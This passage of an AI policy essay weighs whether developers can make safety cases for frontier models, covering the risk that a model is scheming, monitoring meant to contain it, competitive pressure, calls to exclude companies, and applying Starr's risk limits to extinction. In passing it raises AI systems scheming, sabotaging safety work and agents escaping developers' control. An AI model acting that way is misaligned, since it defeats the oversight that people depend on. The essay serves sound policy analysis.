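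That target would be hard to meet even if every test and every study of a model's internal activity came out well, and a careful reviewer's estimate of the chance that the model was scheming fell to 3 per cent. If a scheming model would probably cause a catastrophe, the company would still have to reduce the risk about twelvefold, perhaps by showing that its monitoring could contain such a model. It would have to do this with methods developed in a hurry and tested mainly on models that weren't scheming.

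Scheming is only one part of the case. The company would also have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model and its own staff from using it to seize power. It might speed up this work with earlier AI systems, but then it would need to show that those systems had not sabotaged the work.

Competition makes the problem worse. If a high-assurance safety case took several years to finish, a company that waited for one would fall far behind. A relatively careful developer might decide that stopping would do more harm than good, because it would leave the most powerful systems to less careful rivals. On this view, companies will probably go ahead without such a case, and officials who expect one are planning for the wrong situation. Tests that could provide persuasive evidence of danger would then be more useful than tests designed mainly for use in a safety case.

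The competitive argument is much weaker if the law applies to every developer, since no company would gain by skipping the work. A requirement can be useful even when nobody can meet it. If a company has to identify the step it cannot prove, officials learn why they should not feel reassured, and the law can stop training until the company can prove it. The law would need to be international, or at least cover the countries where the leading developers work.

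Governments could also accept a weaker case. A company might be able to argue that the risk was below 5 per cent, which would at least exclude the most reckless plans. But a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone equals about 400 million expected deaths, by the arithmetic Kent applied to particle colliders. A document that established only this would clearly give false assurance if it were called a safety case.

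### Giving companies no say

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments should stop looking to AI companies for a solution. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises policymakers who are convinced of the danger not to "give lab heads any sway". They want a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, and say that any plan that fails when a company refuses to agree "is no plan at all".

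For most purposes, they would consult independent researchers and experts in chips, data centres and monitoring foreign powers rather than the heads of AI companies. They give two main reasons. A single chief executive has little power to make things better, because investors could replace anyone who tried to shut a company down, and a competitor would carry on anyway. They also think the leaders of the top companies, as of 2025, were not honest enough to make deals with. If a government really needs a developer's input, they suggest Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as the least bad option, though they have little confidence in this recommendation.

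Their judgement of the executives rests partly on private dealings that outsiders can't check. But a company that would lose billions from a halt should not be able to veto it, however honest its leaders are.

The case for refusing companies' evidence is much weaker than the case for refusing them a vote. Governments learned about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities because Anthropic reported them, and California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of its agents. An agency could demand a developer's records, models and staff testimony without letting the developer negotiate the rules, much as a court can order a defendant to hand over documents. Even a halt would need inspectors who understood what the companies had already built.

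Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that when regulators depend on a company's evidence, it can lead to regulatory capture, as it did to some extent at the Federal Aviation Administration. That is a reason for regulators to have other sources of advice, and to be more wary of a company's good news than its bad news.

### Whether AI safety has lowered the standard

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the technology industry, raises a different objection to AI safety testing. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that older industries settled how much risk the public would accept before judging whether a machine was safe, and that AI companies and safety organisations have skipped this step. They say these groups borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering but use them more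 loosely, which creates only "a veneer of safety".

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped create modern risk analysis for nuclear power. He thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. They say that AI developers now do both jobs and use a supposed arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify lower standards, especially for military AI. An outside auditor who accepted those standards could confirm that a company met them without making anyone safer.

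The criticism fits some of the record well. American law lets developers choose their own thresholds, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. But the criticism fits some people who worry about extinction less well. Buhl and colleagues, who sketched a safety case with a risk limit of one in ten million a year, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop development altogether, are not using extinction as an excuse to build faster.

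Applying Starr's limit to extinction would also make the rules far stricter. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens, and the limit would allow a yearly extinction risk from AI of no more than one in 10,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade works out at over 1 per cent a year, at least a hundred times the limit. A developer whose own head of alignment research holds that view would have trouble meeting the standard that AI Now wants to restore, though a reader who finds his estimate absurd could reject the comparison.
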